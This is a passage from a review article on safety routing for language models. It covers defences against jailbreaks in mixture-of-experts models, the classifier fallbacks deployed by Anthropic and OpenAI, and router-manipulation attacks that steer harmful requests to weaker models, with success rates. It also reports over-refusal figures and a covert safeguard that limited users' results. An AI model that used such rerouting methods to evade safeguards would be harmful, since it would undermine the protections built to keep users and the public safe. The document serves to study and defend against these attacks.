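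Conversations with several turns are harder to defend because each message can look harmless until the last one completes the request. Liang and colleagues trained RASA on successful multi-turn jailbreaks from a fixed, human-written collection. On held-out conversations, harmlessness rose from 0.18 to 0.68 on OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 on Qwen3. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the model's replies, was a more effective attack. The single-turn version of RASA scored only 0.20 against it. A version that chose experts based on the conversation so far scored 0.45 to 0.55, so about half the attacks still succeeded.

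RASA also made the models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions. After training on all three attacks, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.17 to 0.24 on OLMoE and from 0.05 to 0.24 on Qwen3. Full fine-tuning was much worse on Qwen3, where over-refusal was 0.50 to 0.97, depending on the attack. XSTest consists of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so these figures overstate the effect on everyday questions.

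Most of the harmlessness figures depend on one automated judge, GPT-4o-mini. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the final OLMoE model's responses to the three attacks, it scored harmlessness at 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 from GPT-4o-mini, partly because it marked some refusals as failures for revealing details of the topic. The two judges agreed on 92% to 95% of responses, so the main result does not seem to depend on the judge. The largest model tested was Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how the method would work at the scale of current frontier models.

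### SafeMoE and SteerMoE

Liang and colleagues compared RASA with two earlier methods, SafeMoE and SteerMoE, which did little against the jailbreaks. Neither was designed to repair a model that already complies with disguised requests, which matters a good deal when judging SafeMoE's result.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, designed SafeMoE for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer may upload harmful examples, and even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues found that the routes for harmful requests drifted away from the original ones during such training, and that the drift correlated strongly with harmful answers in three models. SafeMoE therefore adds a penalty for drift:

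$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\; D_{KL}\big(p^{(l)}_{align}(x)\,\|\,p^{(l)}(x)\big)$$

Here $p^{(l)}_{align}(x)$ is the routing distribution of the original, safety-trained model at the last token of a harmful instruction $x$, and $p^{(l)}(x)$ is the same distribution for the model being trained. Dividing the router scores by a temperature below 1 before applying softmax concentrates the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. The training program needs only 100 harmful instructions and, by default, applies the penalty once per pass through the customer's data.

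SafeMoE's formula resembles RASA's router loss but uses a different reference. RASA compares the routing of a jailbreak with that of a plainly worded request for the same thing, whereas SafeMoE compares the routing of the same request before and after fine-tuning. If the original model already answers a jailbreak, SafeMoE does nothing to change that route.

SafeMoE performed well for its intended purpose. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones, then measured how often a safety classifier labelled the models' responses to harmful requests unsafe. When the ordinary examples were dialogue summaries, 62% of OLMoE's responses were unsafe after normal fine-tuning, compared with 5% with SafeMoE. When they were database queries, the rates were 64% and 17%. Five larger models, trained only on harmful examples, gave unsafe responses 67% to 84% of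 the time after normal fine-tuning and 2% to 8% of the time with SafeMoE. Training with SafeMoE took about 2% longer than normal fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights, including every expert, and SafeMoE still reduced unsafe responses from 58% to 2%. They take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the experiment. A router's scores depend on the activations it receives, so a penalty on the scores in every layer also discourages changes to the activations. The penalty may have preserved refusals partly by limiting those changes, even where the route itself mattered little.

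SteerMoE changes no weights at all. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, supplied models with harmful prompts followed by either a refusal or an unsafe answer, and counted how often each expert ran on the tokens of each response. The difference between the two rates shows which experts to promote and which to suppress. While the model runs, SteerMoE converts the router's scores to log-probabilities $s_i$ and sets

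$$s_i \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad s_i \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon$$

for the promoted and suppressed experts respectively, with a small $\varepsilon$ such as 0.01. In a layer where four experts have weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, promoting the last one moves it just ahead of the first. With $k = 2$, these two experts would then each supply about half of the output.

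Fayyaz and colleagues report that this raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points across six models. The models still answered all 100 harmless instructions in a check for over-refusal. They also found that routes to unsafe answers remain after safety training. This fits the shortcut hypothesis but does not show that the training caused the routes.

The table gives Liang and colleagues' comparison, with RASA trained on all three attacks.

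| | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE: original | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| OLMoE: SteerMoE | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| OLMoE: SafeMoE | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| OLMoE: RASA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3: original | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3: SteerMoE | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3: SafeMoE | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
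| Qwen3: RASA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

SafeMoE's low scores are unsurprising, since it preserves the routes of models that already answered most of these jailbreaks. SteerMoE's scores are more informative because it aims to make an existing model safer. Its small gains suggest that choosing different experts, without retraining any, gives little protection against these attacks. Unlike SteerMoE, RASA also had the advantage of training on the attacks in the test.

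A company that offers fine-tuning might want to use RASA to repair the experts and then SafeMoE to limit drift when customers train the model, but none of these experiments combined the two.

### Training an expert that always runs

RASA's repairs can help only on tokens that the router sends to a repaired expert. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence in models such as Llama 4 and recent DeepSeek releases, which have shared experts that process every token regardless of the router. It trains small add-on weights for the shared experts, equal to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model's parameters, and leaves the routers and other experts unchanged.

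In tests that included jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and the deletion of safety-related neurons, SEAL reduced the share of successful attacks by up to 60% and lowered average general ability by at most 1.4%. Adding a router defence lowered the success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. Routing errors can't exclude a shared expert, but the layer adds the shared expert's output to the outputs of the experts the router chose, so an unsafe expert can still influence the answer.

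## Deployed systems that send flagged requests to another model

Anthropic and OpenAI both run products with a selector that can move a user's request from one model to another. These selectors affect far more people than any experimental steering gate or retrained router, but nearly all the figures on their errors come from the companies that built them.

### How Claude's fallback works

Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The main difference between the products is therefore the selector that flags requests and what happens to the requests it flags.

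The selector is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check every request. When a classifier flags a request, the system runs it on a less capable model from the Opus line instead of Fable. The answer appears in the same conversation, labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Because the classifiers also check files and search results, a request to summarise a folder could trigger a switch if one document in it is a virology paper.

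The newer Opus models have their own classifiers and fallbacks. The table draws on the help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Distillation here means extracting a model's answers or reasoning, usually to train a competing model.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
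| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No classifier |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

The fallback model, Opus 5, may well answer a biology question that Fable was not allowed to answer. Anthropic permits this because it considers Opus 5 less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. The safeguard therefore relies partly on the fallback model's lower capability and partly on its willingness to refuse.

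In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back. If a classifier wrongly fires on the third message of a 20-message conversation and the user does nothing, the weaker model writes 18 of the 20 answers. Changing it back may not help, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including the earlier request that triggered them. Anthropic suggests editing that message.

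Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

On the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, automatic switching is off until the developer configures it. Until then, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, and a field giving the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only the status code could mistake a blocked request for a completed one.

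Anthropic's billing rules give a rare indication of how its classifiers' error rates compare. Anthropic charges customers when a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier development blocks a request before the model has written anything, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories, including hacking. It explains that the three charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The hacking classifiers must therefore have had a higher rate, but Anthropic gives no number for any category. Under these rules, a customer can be charged for a harmless biology request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

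### What the launch figure measures

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Very different classifiers could produce this trigger rate.

When harmful sessions are rare, the trigger rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be, but it gives almost no information about the miss rate. Suppose that 100 sessions in 100,000 need the safeguard and that the classifiers fire in 5,000, a trigger rate of 5%. If they catch all 100, they also interrupt 4,900 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so the false-positive rate is 4.9% and the miss rate is zero. If they catch none, the false-positive rate is 5.0% and the miss rate is 100%.

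An average over sessions also hides large differences between users. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a virologist would have encountered the fallback constantly and a novelist hardly ever. The share of sessions with a switch also depends on session length. If every session had 20 messages and each message had the same independent chance of triggering a switch, a switch in 5% of sessions would mean a switch on about 0.26% of messages.

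At launch, Anthropic also reported an outside partner's finding that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner disguised them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't measure how many requests the classifiers missed and the model then refused.

The company has not published the share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss in ordinary use. It could estimate this share by examining a sample of the requests that the classifiers let through, since it keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days for safety purposes.

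### Which blocks count as mistakes

Counting a classifier's false positives requires deciding what it should block. Soon after Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, Anthropic listed four categories of cybersecurity request and said what it intended to do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
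| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The question of whether a company's login page can withstand password guessing probably belongs in the second category, so Fable 5 was supposed to pass it to the fallback model even if the company's own security staff asked it. The staff would reasonably consider this a spurious activation, but Anthropic would not.

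Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, by Anthropic's count, the hacking classifiers now block 60% fewer of these uses. This count leaves out blocks that Anthropic intended, so a penetration tester could see no improvement.

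On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and trained a new classifier before restoring access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this one known technique, which the classifier was trained to stop.

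Anthropic made the classifier more permissive with biology. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, then produced new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. That figure covers all biology fallbacks, so some of the drop could come from harmful requests that the classifier now misses. Paddo's summary of the later Fable 5.1 launch instead applies the 85% only to benign questions. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate.

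Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anyone can now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests for exploits or penetration testing still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Anthropic released the current model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same basic arrangement, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos for approved organisations. The help page names fallback models only for Fable 5 and 5.1, so the rules for each topic may have changed in 5.2.

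### The hidden safeguard for AI research

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that Anthropic's announcement did not mention. The announcement covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and in it Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback. But the 319-page system card had a paragraph on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Fable would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user".

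Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing the restriction with a technical safeguard, rather than only through its terms of use, "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

That argument supports having a safeguard but gives no reason to hide it. Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and so cause fewer false positives. This is plausible because someone trying to get past a visible classifier learns from each notice which wording to avoid, so the developer may need to block a wider range of similar requests.

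Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried for people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

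Hiding the safeguard also makes its errors harder to correct. A user who gets a poor answer to a harmless question can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or the classifier has fired by mistake, so they are unlikely to report it. A researcher comparing Fable with another model could mistake the safeguard's effects for the model's own performance. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate of 0.03%.

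Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. A spokesperson told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The help page now lists frontier development as a topic that causes a visible fallback. The topic covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and low-level programming for some unusual chips.

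The reversal addressed the complaints about secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic still restricts other people's use of Fable for frontier research.

### Benchmark scores with the fallback on

Classifiers can also fire on test questions. If they divert a share $f$ of a benchmark's tasks, the score is

$$(1-f)\,m + f\,w$$

where $m$ is the strong model's average score on the tasks it keeps and $w$ is the average score on the diverted tasks. With $f$ at 0.10, $m$ at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.30, the score is 0.57. If the evaluator counts every diverted task as a failure, $w$ is zero and the score falls to 0.54. The result describes the strong model, the classifiers and the fallback together.

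Soon after Fable 5's launch, Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that compares models from different companies, scored it with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. When Fable 5 returned in July, its weights had not changed, but many users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmark called BridgeBench reran its tests and traced the decline to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

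The performance lost to rerouting is easier to see in Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1, because the company tested Mythos 5.1 on the same tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU programming. TechSpot reported the scores for the Fable and Mythos models, and paddo reported the score for Opus 5.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 score |
|---|---|
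| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". None of the tasks was about hacking, so paddo treats the gap as the result of safeguards activating when they shouldn't have. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this, because each has a standard error of about two points, which makes the gap about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference if the two runs were independent. But Anthropic could see which tasks the safeguards interrupted, so its explanation is probably right.

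The gap also gives a rough estimate of the fallback rate. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task on which these safeguards intervened. If it did the same here, and the flagged tasks were of average difficulty for Mythos, the classifiers fired on about 8% of the benchmark's tasks, or five or six. If Opus 4.8 attempted the flagged tasks instead and solved some, the classifiers must have fired on more.

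People choosing a model for everyday work need the score with the fallback on, preferably measured with the classifiers in service, while those tracking how capable AI has become need the score for Mythos. The 13.8-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret for either purpose because it could come from a better model, fewer interruptions or both.

### When the fallback is easier to attack

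Anthropic also ran attack tests on Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards and fallbacks on, which it had not done for earlier models. Some of these tests came from the AI security company Gray Swan. They include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. The table shows the percentages of requests or test runs that fell back to another model, as paddo quotes them from the system card.

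| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 23% | 60% |
| Gray Swan's attacks on coding agents | 95% | 99% |
| Attacks by a stronger attacker | 64% | not given |

In the coding test, Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and no attack on them succeeded. The stronger attacker also failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable answered, and every successful attack was on a response from the fallback model. In a test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model. From these results, paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the system, because it sends the requests that look most dangerous to the model that is easiest to attack.

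The results do not quite establish that, because the classifiers determined which requests Fable answered, presumably the less dangerous ones. Its perfect record may therefore partly reflect easier attacks. A fair comparison would test both models on the same attacks.

Anthropic's alignment assessment, which compared Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks with Mythos 5.1 alone, is better evidence. The company found Fable slightly less aligned, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. For those requests, a missed activation would be more likely to lead to a safe response than a correct activation would ($e < b$ in the notation used earlier).

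Falling back to a weaker model can still be worthwhile if the danger depends on the model's ability. A weaker model that tries to help with a biological weapon may be less dangerous than a stronger one that helps only occasionally. But in a prompt injection, the attacker wants the agent to follow hidden instructions, such as an instruction to send out a private file. Even a weak model can do that, so switching to one offers little protection and may make the attack easier.

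### OpenAI's routers

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's safety router to send messages to a more careful model, though not necessarily a weaker one. In September 2025 the company announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI considered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more consistent at following its safety guidelines.

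The router decides separately for each message, so a mistaken switch can end with the next message. But a conversation can also switch back and forth between models with noticeably different styles. Users who preferred GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth, complained that ChatGPT was replacing it without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Naming the model on request is weaker than notifying users, because they have to suspect a switch before they ask about it.

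OpenAI used a fallback more like Anthropic's for its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It sent requests that appeared to involve risky cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2, and users could verify their identity to regain access to the newer model. In February 2026 a fault wrongly flagged some users, who then received answers from GPT-5.2. It is hard for a programmer to tell such a fault from a decline in the model itself. The same was true when ChatGPT's router broke down in August 2025.

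In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT to choose which protections apply to an account. The system uses signals such as the account's age and the times of day when its owner is active to estimate whether the owner is under 18. If it predicts that the owner is, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI also applies the teenage protections when it is unsure, which in effect sets a low threshold, because it considers failing to identify a teenager worse than inconveniencing an adult.

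Base rates are less of a problem here than for weapons requests, because teenagers are not rare. Suppose that 10% of users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. Two thirds of the accounts with teenage protections would then belong to teenagers, whereas only about 4% of the flagged requests in the earlier illustration were harmful. But errors last longer, because a classifier that misjudges one message may judge the next correctly, while a teenager mistaken for an adult goes without the protections in every conversation until the estimate changes.

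### Notice, duration and appeal

The systems differ most in how long a mistake lasts. A mistake by ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations affects one message, a mistaken Claude fallback usually affects the rest of the conversation, and a mistaken age prediction affects the whole account. Two systems with the same false-positive rate per decision could therefore inconvenience users to very different degrees.

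A long switch is easier to tolerate when users are clearly notified, because they can then reverse it or move to a new conversation. Claude's apps notify users automatically. On the API, the customer's software receives the stop reason, so whether users learn of the block depends on the developer.

Users can challenge some decisions. Anthropic lets them report a wrong block and says the reports help it narrow its classifiers, but reporting a block does not lift it. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie. This process does not fix the opposite error, because a teenager with adult access has no reason to ask for a correction.

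An attacker and a defender may send exactly the same request. Verified access addresses this problem, which better classification cannot solve. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it also considers what it calls account trust signals when its Opus classifiers check a request. When Fable 5.1 launched, the life sciences programme accepted only US organisations, according to paddo. Anthropic has since expanded both programmes.

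User reports suggest that verification does not always remove the obstacle. One person who claimed to be in the cybersecurity programme wrote on Hacker News that Fable was still unusable for writing intrusion-detection rules, which is defensive work. As paddo points out, a couple of forum comments are not a survey. Measuring the problem would require the fallback rate among verified users, broken down by type of work.

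## Inputs written to change the selector's choice

Most selectors read text that users write, so users have some influence over the selector's choice. When Claude's classifiers block a harmless request, the user can reword it and try again. An attacker can do the same with a harmful request, and can learn a little more about which wordings get through from each visible notice of a switch.

### Why attack the selector

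Suppose a service has a strong model that refuses nearly every harmful request and a weak one that answers most of them. Getting the strong model to comply may be very difficult, but an attacker doesn't need to if changing the input sends the request to the weak model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) calls the software that decides which models handle a query the "control plane". A control plane has integrity if users' queries cannot subvert its decisions. The paper treats control plane integrity as a separate problem from the robustness of the models.

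An attacker may also want to trigger a safeguard. For example, a prompt injection may be more likely to succeed if a classifier flags it and the system routes the task to a weaker fallback model.

### Three aims

In their RerouteGuard study of January 2026, Zhang and colleagues classify attacks on routers by what the attacker wants.

| Aim | Change of route | Likely attacker | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
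| Raising cost | A simple query goes to the strong model | Someone who intercepts and alters other people's queries | The operator pays more for a similar answer |
| Lowering quality | A difficult query goes to the weak model | The same | The user gets a worse answer |
| Avoiding safeguards | A harmful query goes to a weak or unfiltered model | The user | A model answers a request that the strong model would probably refuse |

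Ordinary users can also have a motive for the first kind. Shafran and colleagues point out that an application may charge a flat price that makes sense only if most queries go to the cheap model, so a user who always reaches the expensive model gets it at a discount.

All three attacks make the router choose the wrong branch. If the selector is a gate for a single safeguard, the third aim is to cause a missed activation.

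### How far the routes moved

Zhang and colleagues tested four open-source routers built to save money, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. One router compares the query with earlier queries, and another uses matrix factorisation, a technique common in recommendation systems. The other two are a small BERT text classifier and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

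The harmful prompts were 50 requests, each written plainly and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250. For each router, the researchers set the threshold so that half the prompts went to each model before any attack. They then added text to the prompts and used an automated classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. Some attackers could see the router's scores, and others had no access to the router. In the table, "rerouted" means the share of prompts sent to GPT-4o before the attack that went to Mixtral after it.

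| Router | Harmful answers before attack | Rerouted, attacker sees scores | Harmful answers | Rerouted, attacker has no access | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 92.4% | 73.4% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to earlier queries | 45.2% | 44.8% | 58.9% | 10.2% | 46.7% |
| BERT | 45.2% | 23.4% | 52.4% | 13.5% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3 | 40.4% | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.8% | 50.8% |

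An attack that could see the Llama 3 router's scores had little effect on it and backfired slightly, because more prompts switched to GPT-4o than away from it. An attack that used full knowledge of the router's weights did no better, rerouting 5.5% of prompts. But the attack that needed no access to the router rerouted 35.8%, so the router resisted the first two attacks but not rerouting in general.

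Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding text tends to make a query look more complex, which favours the strong model. This would also explain why raising cost was the easiest aim. On school mathematics questions, attackers who could see the scores redirected 86% to 99% of the cheap model's queries to GPT-4o, depending on the router.

Requests disguised with long or garbled jailbreak text were harder to reroute than short, readable ones, perhaps because the disguise weakened the effect of the text meant for the router. If an attacker needs to mislead both the router and the model, the text written for one may therefore interfere with the text written for the other.

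Both models are now very old and the routers date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. But how a change of route leads to harmful answers does not depend on the models' age.

### What a change of route is worth

Let $w$ be the share of harmful prompts that go to the weak model, and let $h_{weak}$ and $h_{strong}$ be the shares of these prompts that each model answers harmfully. The system's overall rate should be about

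$$H = w\,h_{weak} + (1-w)\,h_{strong}$$

On the 250 prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% and GPT-4o to 10.4%. The matrix factorisation router already sent half the prompts to Mixtral before the attack. The attack moved 92.4% of the other half to Mixtral as well, which raised $w$, the share sent to Mixtral, from 50% to 96.2%. The formula then predicts a harmful-answer rate of 0.962 × 76 + 0.038 × 10.4, or about 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%.

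The formula assumes that the prompts sent to each model are equally dangerous on average, and that the added text doesn't itself make a model more or less willing to help. Its predictions for all the other attacks are within four percentage points of the measured rates, so the attacks seem to have worked almost entirely by changing which model answered. The Llama 3 router's measured rates were always somewhat lower than predicted, even without an attack (40.4% measured, 43.2% predicted), so it may have sent a few more of the riskiest prompts to GPT-4o.

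The same formula applies to quality. GPT-4o scored 58 on the mathematics questions and Mixtral scored 14. An attack that sent 97.4% of the questions to Mixtral cut the matrix factorisation system's score from 38.0 to 15.1, as the formula predicts.

Rerouting alone can't push $H$ above the weak model's own rate of harmful answers. If the weak model had answered only 12% of the prompts harmfully, the worst attack would have raised the overall rate from 11.2% to 11.9%, even though it changed just as many routes. Making the weakest model safer can thus protect a service whose router is easy to manipulate. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) give a similar condition in *False Floors*. They describe a system that costs less than the best single model and does no more harm, but they say this result holds only if attackers cannot influence the routing or the model they can force is itself safe.

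### Harmful prompts on the cheap route without an attack

These routers predict which model will give the better answer, not how dangerous a request is, so they can treat a harmful request in simple language as an easy query. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) measured where 50 harmful requests went when nobody tried to influence the router. With default thresholds, the matrix factorisation router sent 4% of them to GPT-4o, the BERT router 8% and the Llama 3 router 48%. The weak model in this test, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all of them in plain wording. By the mixing formula, the matrix factorisation system would have given harmful answers to 96% of the plainly worded requests.

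Amazon's commercial router for two Llama 3 models sent 69% of plain harmful requests to the stronger model, while its router for two Claude models sent 10%.

Kassem and colleagues' results make Zhang and colleagues' starting point look too favourable. Zhang and colleagues calculated each threshold from the harmful prompts themselves, to split them evenly. For the matrix factorisation router, the threshold was 0.103, compared with 0.160 to 0.262 on three ordinary benchmarks. A service would normally set its threshold using ordinary traffic. At any of the benchmark thresholds, at least half of the harmful prompts, and probably many more, would have gone to Mixtral before the attack. The rise from 42.8% to 73.4% probably overstates what an attacker would gain in ordinary use, because more of the harm would already occur without the attack.

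A safety classifier such as Anthropic's has a different task from a quality router, and its developers train it on examples of harmful requests. Results for quality routers don't show how easily an attacker could mislead a safety classifier.

### When a model's own suspicion is the signal

Bhatti and Vaddina studied a newer model and a signal more closely related to safety. An AI agent that encounters a prompt injection sometimes remarks that the hidden instructions look suspicious, and a system could use this remark as the signal for a gate. In the recorded runs they analysed, harm occurred in 0.4% of the runs where the agent flagged the instructions and 63% of those where it did not, so the flag looks like an excellent signal. Some of that gap may come from the grading, since one automated judge supplied both the flag and the harm label.

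They then simulated an attacker who knows which model it faces and picks from a few published attacks. They chose the attack using half of the repeated runs and scored it on the other half. GPT-5.4's rate of flagging fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The other models' rates could not go any lower.

The effect of suppressing flags on harm depended on which model took over. Bhatti and Vaddina used the recorded runs to estimate harm in a system that passes the task to a second model whenever the first raises no flag. When the attacker lowered the flag rate, estimated harm fell by 5 to 11 percentage points, because one possible second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted nearly all the attacks. Without that model, the same attacker raised estimated harm by 2 to 9 points. They did not test the system live, but the estimates show that the number of suppressed flags cannot predict the harm.

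A router that chooses a model from the user's first message also cannot account for the hidden instructions, which arrive later. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. The best models in that test were already nearly safe, so a router could help more where models have complementary weaknesses.

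### A detector in front of the router

Zhang and colleagues' defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that checks each query before the router receives it. They trained it on pairs of queries to tell whether both were of the same kind, normal or manipulated. In use, it compares each new query with four normal ones from its training data. The system blocks the query if the classifier judges it to be of a different kind in at least three comparisons.

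Training on pairs made a large difference. A version that judged each query alone wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Two simpler defences also failed. A filter for improbable text missed every manipulation written in natural language. A majority vote among the four routers hardly helped, because the same added text usually misled all of them.

RerouteGuard's accuracy was 99% to 100% for every combination of attack and benchmark, on test sets with equal numbers of normal and manipulated queries. The study reports an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test on 11,421 difficult but normal questions, RerouteGuard wrongly flagged about 4%.

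The researchers tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. Attackers who could see both the router's and the detector's scores never succeeded. With full access to both systems, attackers succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. The failure of the score-based attack could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, since the researchers tried only one balance between misleading the router and evading the detector.

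A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues tested the detector only against attempts to raise costs. They trained it on simple, harmless queries with and without added text and did not test it on the 250 harmful prompts, so its performance against attempts to avoid safeguards is unknown.

The detector is also a selector, with its own missed and spurious activations. If one query in 1,000 is manipulated and the detector catches them all, only about 3.9% of the queries it blocks are real attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and about 2.4% at a rate of 4%. Sending flagged queries to a fixed model would be less disruptive than blocking them, but the right model depends on the attacker's aim. The strong model is the safe choice for a harmful request, although using it helps an attacker who wants to raise costs. RerouteGuard distinguishes normal from manipulated queries but doesn't identify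 the attacker's aim.

Another approach is to give users less control over the signal. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that routers rely on information from the application, such as task type and the customer's account tier, and on a fixed list of cases in which safety overrides cost. This should work well for an application with a few known tasks. In a general chatbot, though, the danger is usually in the text, so a safety selector still has to read it. The paper also warns of a slower attack on routers that learn from their own past decisions. Someone who submits many queries and can observe or influence how they are routed might gradually bias the router's next version.

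### Training routers and experts together

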